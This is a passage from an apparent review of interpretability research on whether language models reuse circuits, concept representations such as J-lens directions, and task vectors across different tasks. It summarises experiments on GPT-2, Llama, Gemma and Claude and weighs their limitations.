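*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies tasks that are much more alike. In each one, GPT-2 Small must continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months spread across sentences such as "Anna was born in March. Tom was born in April. Sue was born in".

They removed components one at a time and kept only those the model needed to retain 80% of its performance. Four heads mattered for all three kinds of sequence, and removing any one of them cost at least 27% of performance on each. The researchers worked out roughly what three of the four do:

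- A head in layer 4 links neighbouring members of a sequence, but only if they are in order. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, this head linked the months and ignored the numerals.
- A head in layer 7 carries this information to the end of the prompt.
- A head in layer 9 attends to the most recent member, "April" in the example.

The MLP block in layer 9 then seems to produce the next member. On most prompts, the right answer first appeared in the logit lens after that block, and removing the block reduced performance by over 90% on every task. Llama 2 7B, a much larger model, has heads with similar roles.

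Lan and colleagues then removed the heads they had found in Llama and tested it on other problems. Without the heads it uses for sequences of months, Llama got all of the two-digit additions and 94% of the subtractions wrong. When they removed random heads instead, it got 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions wrong. They take this as a sign that arithmetic shares circuits with counting.

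Perhaps it does, but random heads are a weak comparison. Most random heads probably matter little for any task, so the result could mean only that the heads being studied are important in general. If removing them also stopped Llama from finishing the sentence about Mary and John, we would have no reason to think they had anything to do with numbers.

### Adding two circuits together

If a network consists of reusable parts, combining the circuits for two tasks might produce a circuit for a third. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a small transformer they trained from scratch to edit strings in ten ways. Given A B C D, for example, "echo" repeats the last letter (A B C D D), "repeat" writes the whole string twice, and "reverse" writes it backwards.

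The circuit for each string edit is a small set of neuron activations that can perform the edit while every other activation stays at its average value. The circuit for copying a string unchanged was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The circuit for "repeat" could also copy with 90% accuracy, but the circuit for copying could not repeat, which makes sense if copying is part of repeating.

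The researchers then merged pairs of circuits, keeping every activation that was in either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could echo on its own, but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. However, merging the "reverse" circuit with the one for "swap", which exchanges the first and last letters, lowered accuracy at reversing strings from 96% to 45%.

Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as evidence of some modularity. Another explanation is that a merged circuit contains more of the network. The complete model can echo, and the word "echo" is in its input, so a larger set of neurons may include enough of the real echo mechanism to work. Adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons to the "repeat" circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

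The overlap figures are also hard to interpret. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, but the largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.24. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse on each other's tasks than many pairs that overlapped less.

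### Removing the wrong circuit

None of these studies shows whether two tasks share parts because they use the same method or because nearly every task needs those parts. Li and Subramani designed their study to distinguish between these possibilities.

Besides addition and the name task, they used Boolean logic (evaluating "true and (false or true)", for example), a multiple-choice version of the colour task, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used an attribution method to score every component and listed the top 10%. A task's circuit $S$ consists of the components in at least half of that task's lists.

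Their first measure, reuse, is about consistency within a task. If $C_i$ is the list for example $i$, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's list has 20 components and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, that example scores 0.9.

The second measure is about specificity. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that the model loses on task $A$ when the researchers remove task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

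$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits in turn lowers it by 59 points on average. The gap is only one point, so the addition circuit is barely more important to addition than a circuit for another task, such as answering science questions.

They calculated both measures for whole components and for individual MLP neurons. They repeated everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses different rules to pass credit backwards through the network.

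| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A model uses nearly the same components for every addition problem, but it also uses many of them for everything else it does. The circuit of neurons for addition is specific to that task, but it includes only a small fraction of the neurons that matter for any one problem.

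The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three models, the gap was about zero.

Even the components that two tasks' circuits didn't share were mostly not specific to one task. Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, this time using stricter circuits whose components appeared in every example's list. This harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained the components, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

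### Big parts and small parts

Some of this overlap comes from ranking whole MLP blocks against single attention heads, which are much smaller. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, each with 9,216 neurons. The top 10% contains 24 components, and under EAP-IG, an average of 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks for every task. Any two lists that each include 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18. High reuse and high overlap are therefore almost unavoidable, even if each task uses different neurons inside the blocks.

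Removing most of a model's MLP blocks could also affect the specificity gap, because the model will probably do badly at everything. If removing either of two circuits leaves the model guessing, both performance drops are as large as they can be and no gap can appear. Testing smaller circuits is a partial check on this. Circuits made of the top 5% of components still showed little specificity in most cases, but with the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

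In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits under EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks, and the study doesn't examine what they do. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they aren't contributing anything. Another attends to the relevant parts of the prompt, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in the name task. The third splits its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and picks out the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These look like general-purpose heads, although attention patterns don't show what a head does with the information.

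A model can reuse the same components heavily on a task it can't do. Li and Subramani followed OLMo 2 1B through its training and found that the same components recurred most reliably within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens. The model was close to guessing on four of the six tasks for most of its main training phase, so those early components can't have been a successful method for addition.

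### The circuit depends on how researchers look for it

Circuits found by RelP and EAP-IG for the same task overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the two methods' circuits for one task would share about 7 or 8 components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks would share about 14.

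The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the average EAP-IG circuit, while RelP included many more attention heads. This doesn't necessarily mean that one method is wrong, since several different circuits can explain the same behaviour. But it does mean that overlap figures from different studies aren't comparable. The 78% from GPT-2 Medium comes from path patching and counts only heads, whereas the 0.56 comes largely from MLP blocks, which the earlier study left out.

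Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to test sparse features in Gemma 2 2B as a possible compromise between blocks, which may be too coarse, and neurons, which may be too fine. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, compared with over 90% for components on every task. The specificity gaps were also almost the same, at 28% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. The one clear advantage of features was that their circuits had only about a tenth as many units.

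Most of the increase in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. This suggests Gemma has some features that it uses for many different sums, which the neuron analysis had missed.

The name task shows why consistency can be misleading. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing the most important features of each example made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name vary between sentences. A circuit built only from recurring features would therefore miss the part of the prompt that determines the answer.

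### A common method or common machinery?

Li and Subramani argue that the three earlier studies treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. This criticism is fair for the arithmetic test in Llama but applies less well to the name and colour tasks, because Merullo and colleagues also found two tasks with much lower overlap, described what the shared heads do, and correctly predicted how the mover heads would respond to an intervention.

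The mover heads could fit both descriptions. They turned up in the capitals task too, so they may be machinery that many tasks need. They also carry out an identifiable step, finding a word or fact and copying it to the output. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that models develop reusable routines of this kind that help them handle new situations.

The MLP blocks give much less reason to think that different tasks share a method, because the neuron circuits barely overlap. Apart from the two sets of science questions, no pair of tasks had a neuron overlap above 0.19 in any model. However, some neurons could be hard to detect because their role varies between examples, and larger models might be organised differently.

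The study also didn't include multi-step tasks, so it can't show whether a two-hop question uses the same parts of the network as the two single questions it contains. In the small models that learned to combine facts, two-hop questions used some different parts, because the second hop relied on a separate copy of the facts in the upper layers.

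## Does one internal representation of a concept serve many tasks?

Tasks that depend on different neurons can still use the same representation as input. For example, the neurons used to recall a country's capital and those used to recall its language might all respond to a single "France" direction in the residual stream. Alternatively, the model could convert "France" into a different form for each question, in which case changing one form would not affect the other answers.

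For countries, there is strong evidence that Claude uses one direction for many questions. The evidence is much weaker for animals and small numbers. Some tasks also seem to use a separate representation of a concept, even when the shared one is present.

### One edit, many questions

The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where swapping the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" made Claude give China's capital, language and continent. The researchers made the same edit in every prompt, at every token position across a band of intermediate layers.

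Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a question about currency, which Claude answered with "yuan". Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. That claim is slightly too strong, because separate copies could all lie partly along the same direction. The lookups also start from the same input, since every prompt contains the word "France". The model could have converted that input into something specific to each question by the intermediate layers, but the result suggests that it hadn't.

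The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Each category had four members, which can be swapped in twelve ways, counting each direction separately, so the test had 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of them. It worked in 42 of the 48 country trials and none of the number-word trials. The other 34 successes were in months and animals, mostly months.

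In the failed trials, Claude usually kept giving the correct answer for the original word, and the new answer often appeared lower in its ranking. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so many of the failed edits had pushed the model toward the new answer, but not far enough. *J-Space* treats the 76 successes as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept, but not that the concept fully determines the answer, which seems about right.

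Gurnee and colleagues could partly predict which swaps would fail. For each concept, they measured how closely the unedited activation $h$ pointed along the concept's J-lens vector $v$:

$$\text{loading} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

They averaged this over the positions of the concept and the answer. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest. Swaps worked best when the original concept's loading was high. As with the failed two-hop swaps, this doesn't show whether the weaker results at low loading are due to the model or to the J-lens vector.

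The country swaps could also succeed without the model looking anything up. Neel Nanda considers this possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts. The model might have a vague "Frenchness" direction and a separate "capital city" direction, which add up to "Paris". Swapping Frenchness for Chineseness would then give "Beijing". One direction would still serve many questions, but as a loose association rather than as the input to a lookup.

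Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because replacing the middle step of a two-hop question took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer. If both words were just expressions of Frenchness, the two swaps should have worked about equally well in the same layers. But that check used two-hop prompts rather than these one-step country questions, and on some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps did work about equally well.

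### When the model ignores the shared representation

After Claude had read a Spanish passage, swapping its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed the famous author it named, but not the language in which it continued the passage. Claude also said that the passage was in French when asked directly, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. Across eight passages, these answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial.

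The edit hardly affected the other two tasks, one of which was continuing the Spanish text fluently. In the other, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text and asked whether the passage switched languages partway through. Claude still answered yes, although the edit should have made "French" its label for the surrounding text too. The language's name was about equally visible in the J-lens in all four tasks, so a readout alone couldn't have shown which tasks used it.

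The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the Spanish words in the passage kept their original activations, and the model can attend to them directly when it continues the text. The continuation clearly doesn't depend on the "Spanish" label at the question, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the model uses the same label somewhere in the passage.

A second experiment applied its edit everywhere. The stimulus was a short text with line breaks at a roughly fixed width. To continue it properly, a model has to keep track of how many characters are on a line. The researchers gave Claude the same text with one of three tasks:

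| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Normal answer | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | None | Breaks at about the right column | No change |
| Say how many characters are on the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

In the last task, which is the most informative, Claude never outputs a number, but the count appears in the J-lens more often than when Claude has to state it. Changing the count from "forty" to "sixty" changes the letter from F to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

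A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions, so it changes almost nothing when neither is present. The missing effect on line breaks is therefore less informative than it looks. The main finding is that number words don't appear in the J-lens during this task, even though Claude must have some representation of line length to break its lines in sensible places.

These results show that number directions can control Claude's answers, at least for counts in the forties. So the failure of number words in all 48 trials of the first test probably has something to do with small numbers or with those particular questions, rather than with numbers in general.

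### Two forms of the same information

If Claude uses line length without its J-lens vectors, it presumably represents the length in some other form. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it in several ways.

In one experiment, Claude read a passage that called for an adjective as the next word. When asked to predict that word, Claude chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Likewise, Claude used tense, dialect, tone and other properties for prediction, but whether their names appeared depended on the question. For example, it continued a passage written in British spelling with "colour" whether or not the name of the dialect was readable in the J-lens.

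Another experiment separated the two forms more directly. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. They measured the strength of "python" in the J-lens. They also built a probe for real Python code and removed the part of it that J-lens vectors could account for. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

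Telling Claude to imagine the property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but barely changed the probe's reading. Real examples of the property changed the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations but didn't always bring the name into the J-lens. For example, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. So Claude can hold a label such as "Python" without representing the code itself as Python, and the reverse can also happen.

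Even the shared label can have different functions in different layers. The researchers gave Claude a sentence that implied a country, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in late layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in earlier layers had little effect when Claude was asked to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing another country's vector did much less harm. The model apparently needs to represent an answer in earlier layers in order to avoid giving it.

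A study by Bogdan and Lindsey, which Gurnee and colleagues cite, found a similar split for facts about people and things in a text. The model stored the same fact in one format while the text was about that person or thing and in another format afterwards. It could use only the first format to answer explicit questions.

Nanda suggests that some concepts get a shared representation because many circuits produce them and many others use them. Training should then favour a consistent direction for each concept, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses doesn't need this consistency. For example, "basketball" is useful in many contexts, while the number of characters on the current line is mostly useful for deciding when to end it.

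### What the model can do without it

All of these experiments changed one concept at a time. To see which abilities depend on shared concepts more generally, Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks with its most active J-lens directions removed, as in the school mathematics experiment. They used three versions of this ablation, which covered different ranges of layers. Apart from the mathematics problems, with and without written steps, the tasks fell into two groups:

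| Scores at or near normal, even under the heaviest ablation | Scores well below those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing an analogy |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Summarising a text |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | Multi-hop questions |
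| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Writing a sonnet |

The researchers describe this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. Multi-hop questions and ciphers fit that description well. Trivia and multiple-choice questions fit it less well, because both test knowledge but they fell on opposite sides of the division.

A simpler description would be that the tasks on the left let the model choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, while most of those on the right require it to produce its own answer. The ablation could contribute to the gap because it protects the likely next words but not the words the model will need later, and a sonnet or a summary depends on many of those. In a long answer, a bad word also becomes part of the input for the words that follow. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would show how much of the gap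 comes from the format.

The J-space is the part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "doesn't need the J-space", which would make their division true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

On ordinary text, the ablation changed Claude's predictions much less than it did on multi-hop questions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something Claude had inferred from the context but hadn't stated, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without those directions, Claude still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic. This result is harder to attribute to the format, because every prediction in this test was a single next word. *J-Space* cautions that stronger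 ablations, or ablations in later layers, can also damage coherence, so the separation between inference and fluency isn't absolute.

### How much the J-space holds

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers rebuilt activations from more and more of them, stopping when the next vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median count was about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in the activation beyond what random directions explained.

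Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark", its J-lens readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave it lists of 80 words and counted how many were among the top 25 readouts at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When they belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words Claude hadn't reached yet. It seems to have been representing the category rather than remembering the list. When a list of animals changed to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

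The capacity also depends on what the model is doing. While copying a sentence, Claude could think about citrus fruits and farm animals at the same time, and words for both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. Words for a fruit and the answer to a sum rarely appeared at the same token. Competition affected the sum most, reducing the share of trials in which its answer appeared from 95% to 72%.

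This shared content appears only from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100. In earlier layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly show the next word. These boundaries come from statistics of the J-lens, so they could reflect where the method works rather than where the model changes.

One experiment checked the lower boundary without using the lens. The researchers ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with an input that blended two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it jumped to one country or the other, even when the two names were blended almost equally. The model seems to settle on a country at about the depth where country names first become reliably readable.

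### How one direction reaches many parts

One direction can serve many tasks only if many parts of the network respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each MLP block responds to different directions from the previous layer. Blocks in the middle of the network responded up to ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Directions written by single neurons produced no stronger a response than random ones.

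Part of the tenfold figure probably comes from the method itself, because the J-lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output, and a direction that the next block amplifies will usually have a larger effect. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of a special communication channel than it first appears.

The results for attention heads are more convincing because they include an intervention. The researchers identified the 1% of heads in these layers that were best at copying J-lens vectors from one token position to another. They then injected a concept such as "lightning" while Claude was reading a question, and later asked it what the injected thought was. Claude reported the concept on 54% of trials normally, but on only 9% with those heads disabled. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower this rate. On ordinary text, disabling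 the copying heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

### Shared sums and shared languages

Sparse features provide evidence that doesn't depend on the J-lens. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. It was active on "36 + 59" and also on a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the model needed the same addition even though the text didn't present an arithmetic problem.

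The two contexts here share an operation rather than a concept like "France". This is consistent with Li and Subramani's finding that sparse features in Gemma 2 2B recurred across different sums far more reliably than neurons did.

Languages offer another test because they use different words for the same concept. In the earlier example, swapping the English word "big" for "long" changed Claude's Chinese answer, and the word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout. The model therefore seems to represent the meaning of the answer separately from the language it should use.

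Wendler and colleagues had earlier decoded English words from the intermediate layers of a model processing other languages. In 2024, Wu and colleagues went further with the semantic hub hypothesis. They proposed that models map inputs with the same meaning to similar intermediate representations, whatever the language or format, and that the model's dominant language often appears in these representations.

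A model that shares a concept across languages may not share every fact about it. When Ifergan and colleagues edited a fact in BLOOM in one language, the change rarely carried over to languages in other scripts. BLOOM is a much older and weaker model than Claude, so the two results may reflect different models. But both could also hold in one model, if it has a common representation of a country but learned some facts about it separately in each language.

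### Truth may not be one concept

Models seem less likely to share one representation across tasks for correctness than for countries. Researchers can fit a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. If the model had one direction for "this is correct", a probe fitted on trivia should also work on arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that such probes worked well on the kind of data used to fit them but generally transferred poorly to other datasets. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that seemed to need similar skills. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways.

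However, a probe's failure to transfer is weaker evidence against a shared representation than a successful swap is for one. A probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. On trivia questions, that could be how familiar the model is with the person in the question, which wouldn't help the probe classify answers to arithmetic problems. A shared signal could exist alongside these more specific ones without the probe detecting it.

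The J-lens gives a small hint of such a signal. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues inserted words into Claude's responses, such as a wrong capital city or an option that the person it was describing would have rejected. Words such as "false" and "despite" were common in the J-lens in both cases. But these were only readouts, and the two situations may have little in common beyond Claude having said something that didn't fit the context.

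### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a "global workspace", after a theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, specialised systems in the brain work mostly in isolation and share selected information through a small common channel. The theory is meant to explain conscious access in people, but Anthropic says the results don't show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

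In the commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out a weakness in the comparison as a description of how the network is organised. In the traditional theory, every specialised system receives what is in the workspace. A transformer may not have separate systems, only overlapping circuits, many of which may never use the J-space. They think a stream of widely used representations could still exist, but it wouldn't necessarily coordinate the rest of the network as the theory describes.

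Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, are more enthusiastic. They see close parallels in the J-space's limited capacity and its use of one representation for many purposes. In their first draft, they asked for evidence that content enters the J-space all at once rather than gradually, and the experiment with blended country names was one of the later additions that addressed this. An important difference, they note, is that the brain's workspace is supposed to have its own neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in units that also carry everything else. Methods that count the heads or neurons that two tasks share could therefore miss the J-space entirely.

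Nanda takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and says he reproduced the paper's core claims in Qwen. He is less sure about the finer claims on structure and capacity, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. *J-Space* uses a Gemma example to show that "spider" is readable in a small open model, but does not test the effect of changing it. So the cross-task swaps, ablation tests and capacity estimates described here are all results about Claude.

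Gurnee and colleagues list several open problems besides the J-lens's limitations with multi-token concepts and relations. They don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size, or when in training it first appears. They showed that a question can bring a line's length or a sentence's tense into the J-space, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

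## Does the model represent the task itself in a form it can reuse?

Swapping "France" for "China" changed which country's capital Claude named, but Claude still named a capital, so its activations must also contain information about the task. That information could be scattered cues that only make sense in that prompt, or a compact representation of "give the capital" that would work for any country and in any prompt.

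### Moving "give the opposite" to another prompt

Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", most models write "slow". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns from the examples must be in its activations.

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) looked for a representation of the task at the final arrow of the prompt. For antonyms, their method works roughly as follows. They give the model example pairs followed by a new word, such as "early →", and save the activation at the final arrow from a middle layer. Then they run the model on a different word, "fast →", with no examples, and replace the activation at the arrow with the saved one. If the model writes "slow", the saved activation must have carried the task, because the prompt it came from never mentioned "fast".

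Across 18 tasks and seven open models, inserting the saved activation preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. Without it, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy. The saved activation could also override examples that the model could still see. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the activation came from prompts for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the activation 77% and 78% of the time.

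A whole activation contains information about more than the task, so Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the part that represents the task. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many antonym prompts. Then they gave the model prompts with scrambled examples, such as "hot → short, tall → cold, fast →", and replaced one head's output with that head's average from the antonym prompts. If "slow" became more likely, the head probably carried information about the task.

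They scored every head this way across many tasks, and in GPT-J they kept the top 10 of 448. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_{\text{antonym}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_j$$

Adding a task's vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, improved accuracy on prompts without examples. On six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the questions each model got right when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued prompts such as 'The word "fast", means', the opposite word appeared within five tokens 55% of the time with the vector, compared with 1.5% without it.

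The vector can't contain the answer, since it is an average over many different words. But it might only push the model towards a certain kind of output, like the "capital city" direction that Nanda considered for the country swaps. To check, Todd and colleagues decoded each vector with the output matrix and built a substitute that matched only its top 100 words. For capitals, the substitute scored 58%, against 83% for the real vector. For antonyms, it scored 5% against 48%, so the antonym vector holds much more than a preference for certain words.

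Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers. This suggests they trigger computation in later layers rather than doing the task themselves. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model builds a task vector as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but acknowledges that the mechanism is still poorly understood.

### Adding two tasks together

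If tasks are vectors, it might be possible to build a new task by adding up old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, then combined them:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

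Suppose each vector is the sum of a part for which item to pick and a part for what to do with it. Then "first" and "copy" cancel, which leaves "last" and "capital", and the model should answer "Paris". These are GPT-J's accuracies on eight such tasks:

| What to do with the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples | Vector built by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
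| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give its capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the company that makes it | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Make it plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give its opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum beat the directly extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks, though by only a single point on one of them. On three tasks it also beat ten real examples. But it was nearly useless for opposites and French, and did much worse than the examples on tenses and plurals.

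Every task in the table also combines picking an item with changing it. Todd and colleagues suspect that adding the vectors works because picking and changing rely on complementary mechanisms. The experiment doesn't show that adding the vectors for "give the opposite" and "translate into French" would produce a vector for doing both.

### The same task in different words

A prompt can specify the antonym task with an instruction, such as "Write the opposite of this word", or with a list of antonym pairs. If the model has one representation of the task, both prompts should produce it.

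*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the function vector method to instructions. The researchers used 50 datasets and mainly tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. They had a much larger model write candidate instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. They replaced the method's scrambled examples with text that gave no useful information about the task, such as instructions for a different one.

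In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions from under 20% to over 50%. The vectors for the two kinds of prompt came mostly from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each kind, only 7 were shared in the 3B models and 4 in the 8B models, though both numbers are well above the less than one expected by chance.

Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from the larger size of the addition. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by using one kind of prompt to find the heads and the other kind to record their activity. Finding the heads with instructions and recording them on examples mostly worked better than the reverse. This fits a model that first learns to use examples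 and later adapts some minor parts of that machinery for instructions.

The low overlap may be partly because the instruction signal is spread across many heads. The top heads for instructions had much smaller effects than the top heads for examples. When many heads each contribute a little, small differences can determine which 20 rank highest.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, reached a more positive answer by looking for different heads. They read each head's output with the logit lens and searched for words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 16 gave "cities" both for the instruction "The capital city of Japan is" and for the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On questions about who makes a product, the same head gave "companies". On average, 73% of these "lexical task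 heads" were the same for instructions and examples. The study covers 13 models and 17 simple tasks, but its main results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

The threshold for including a head was low, since a task word only needed to appear among the head's top ten words on 10% of the prompts of one style. When the prompt contains an instruction, the head could simply be copying "city" from it. Copying can't explain the result for prompts made of examples, because "England: London; Korea: Seoul" doesn't contain the word "city".

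The researchers then patched these heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs recorded from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, raised it much less. Depending on the task, the patches recovered between 10% and 90% of normal performance. But the researchers scaled up the outputs before patching them in, so the heads may contribute less in an unedited run.

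These heads may help explain why a prompt's wording matters so much. Llama's accuracy on the same antonym questions could differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt. The lexical task heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening them fixed some of the failures. For example, a model asked which company makes the Bluesmobile might answer with the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, because the signal for "name the company" is too weak to overcome the car's association with the film.

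The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Davidson and colleagues picked heads by their effect on the answer, while Zhuonan Yang and colleagues picked them by the words in their output. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) makes a similar comparison within one study, ranking heads by their effect on the answer and separately by how well they represent a concept regardless of the prompt's format. The top 20 heads on each list had almost no overlap, although both kinds were in similar layers. So a model can represent the task in a way that barely depends on the prompt's wording, even though the heads that most affect the answer do depend on it.

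### Do the parts of a task run in successive layers?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, studied 15 two-step tasks in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task turns "fast" into "Slow", which requires finding the opposite and then capitalising it. The prompt contained five examples of the full task and never showed the middle step.

The researchers blocked attention to the examples from a certain layer upwards to see at which layers the model learns each step from them. When they blocked it from the start, the model had no information about the task. When they blocked it late enough, the model had already learned the task and answered "Slow". With a cutoff in between, it often answered "slow", so at that depth it had apparently learned to give the opposite but not yet to capitalise it.

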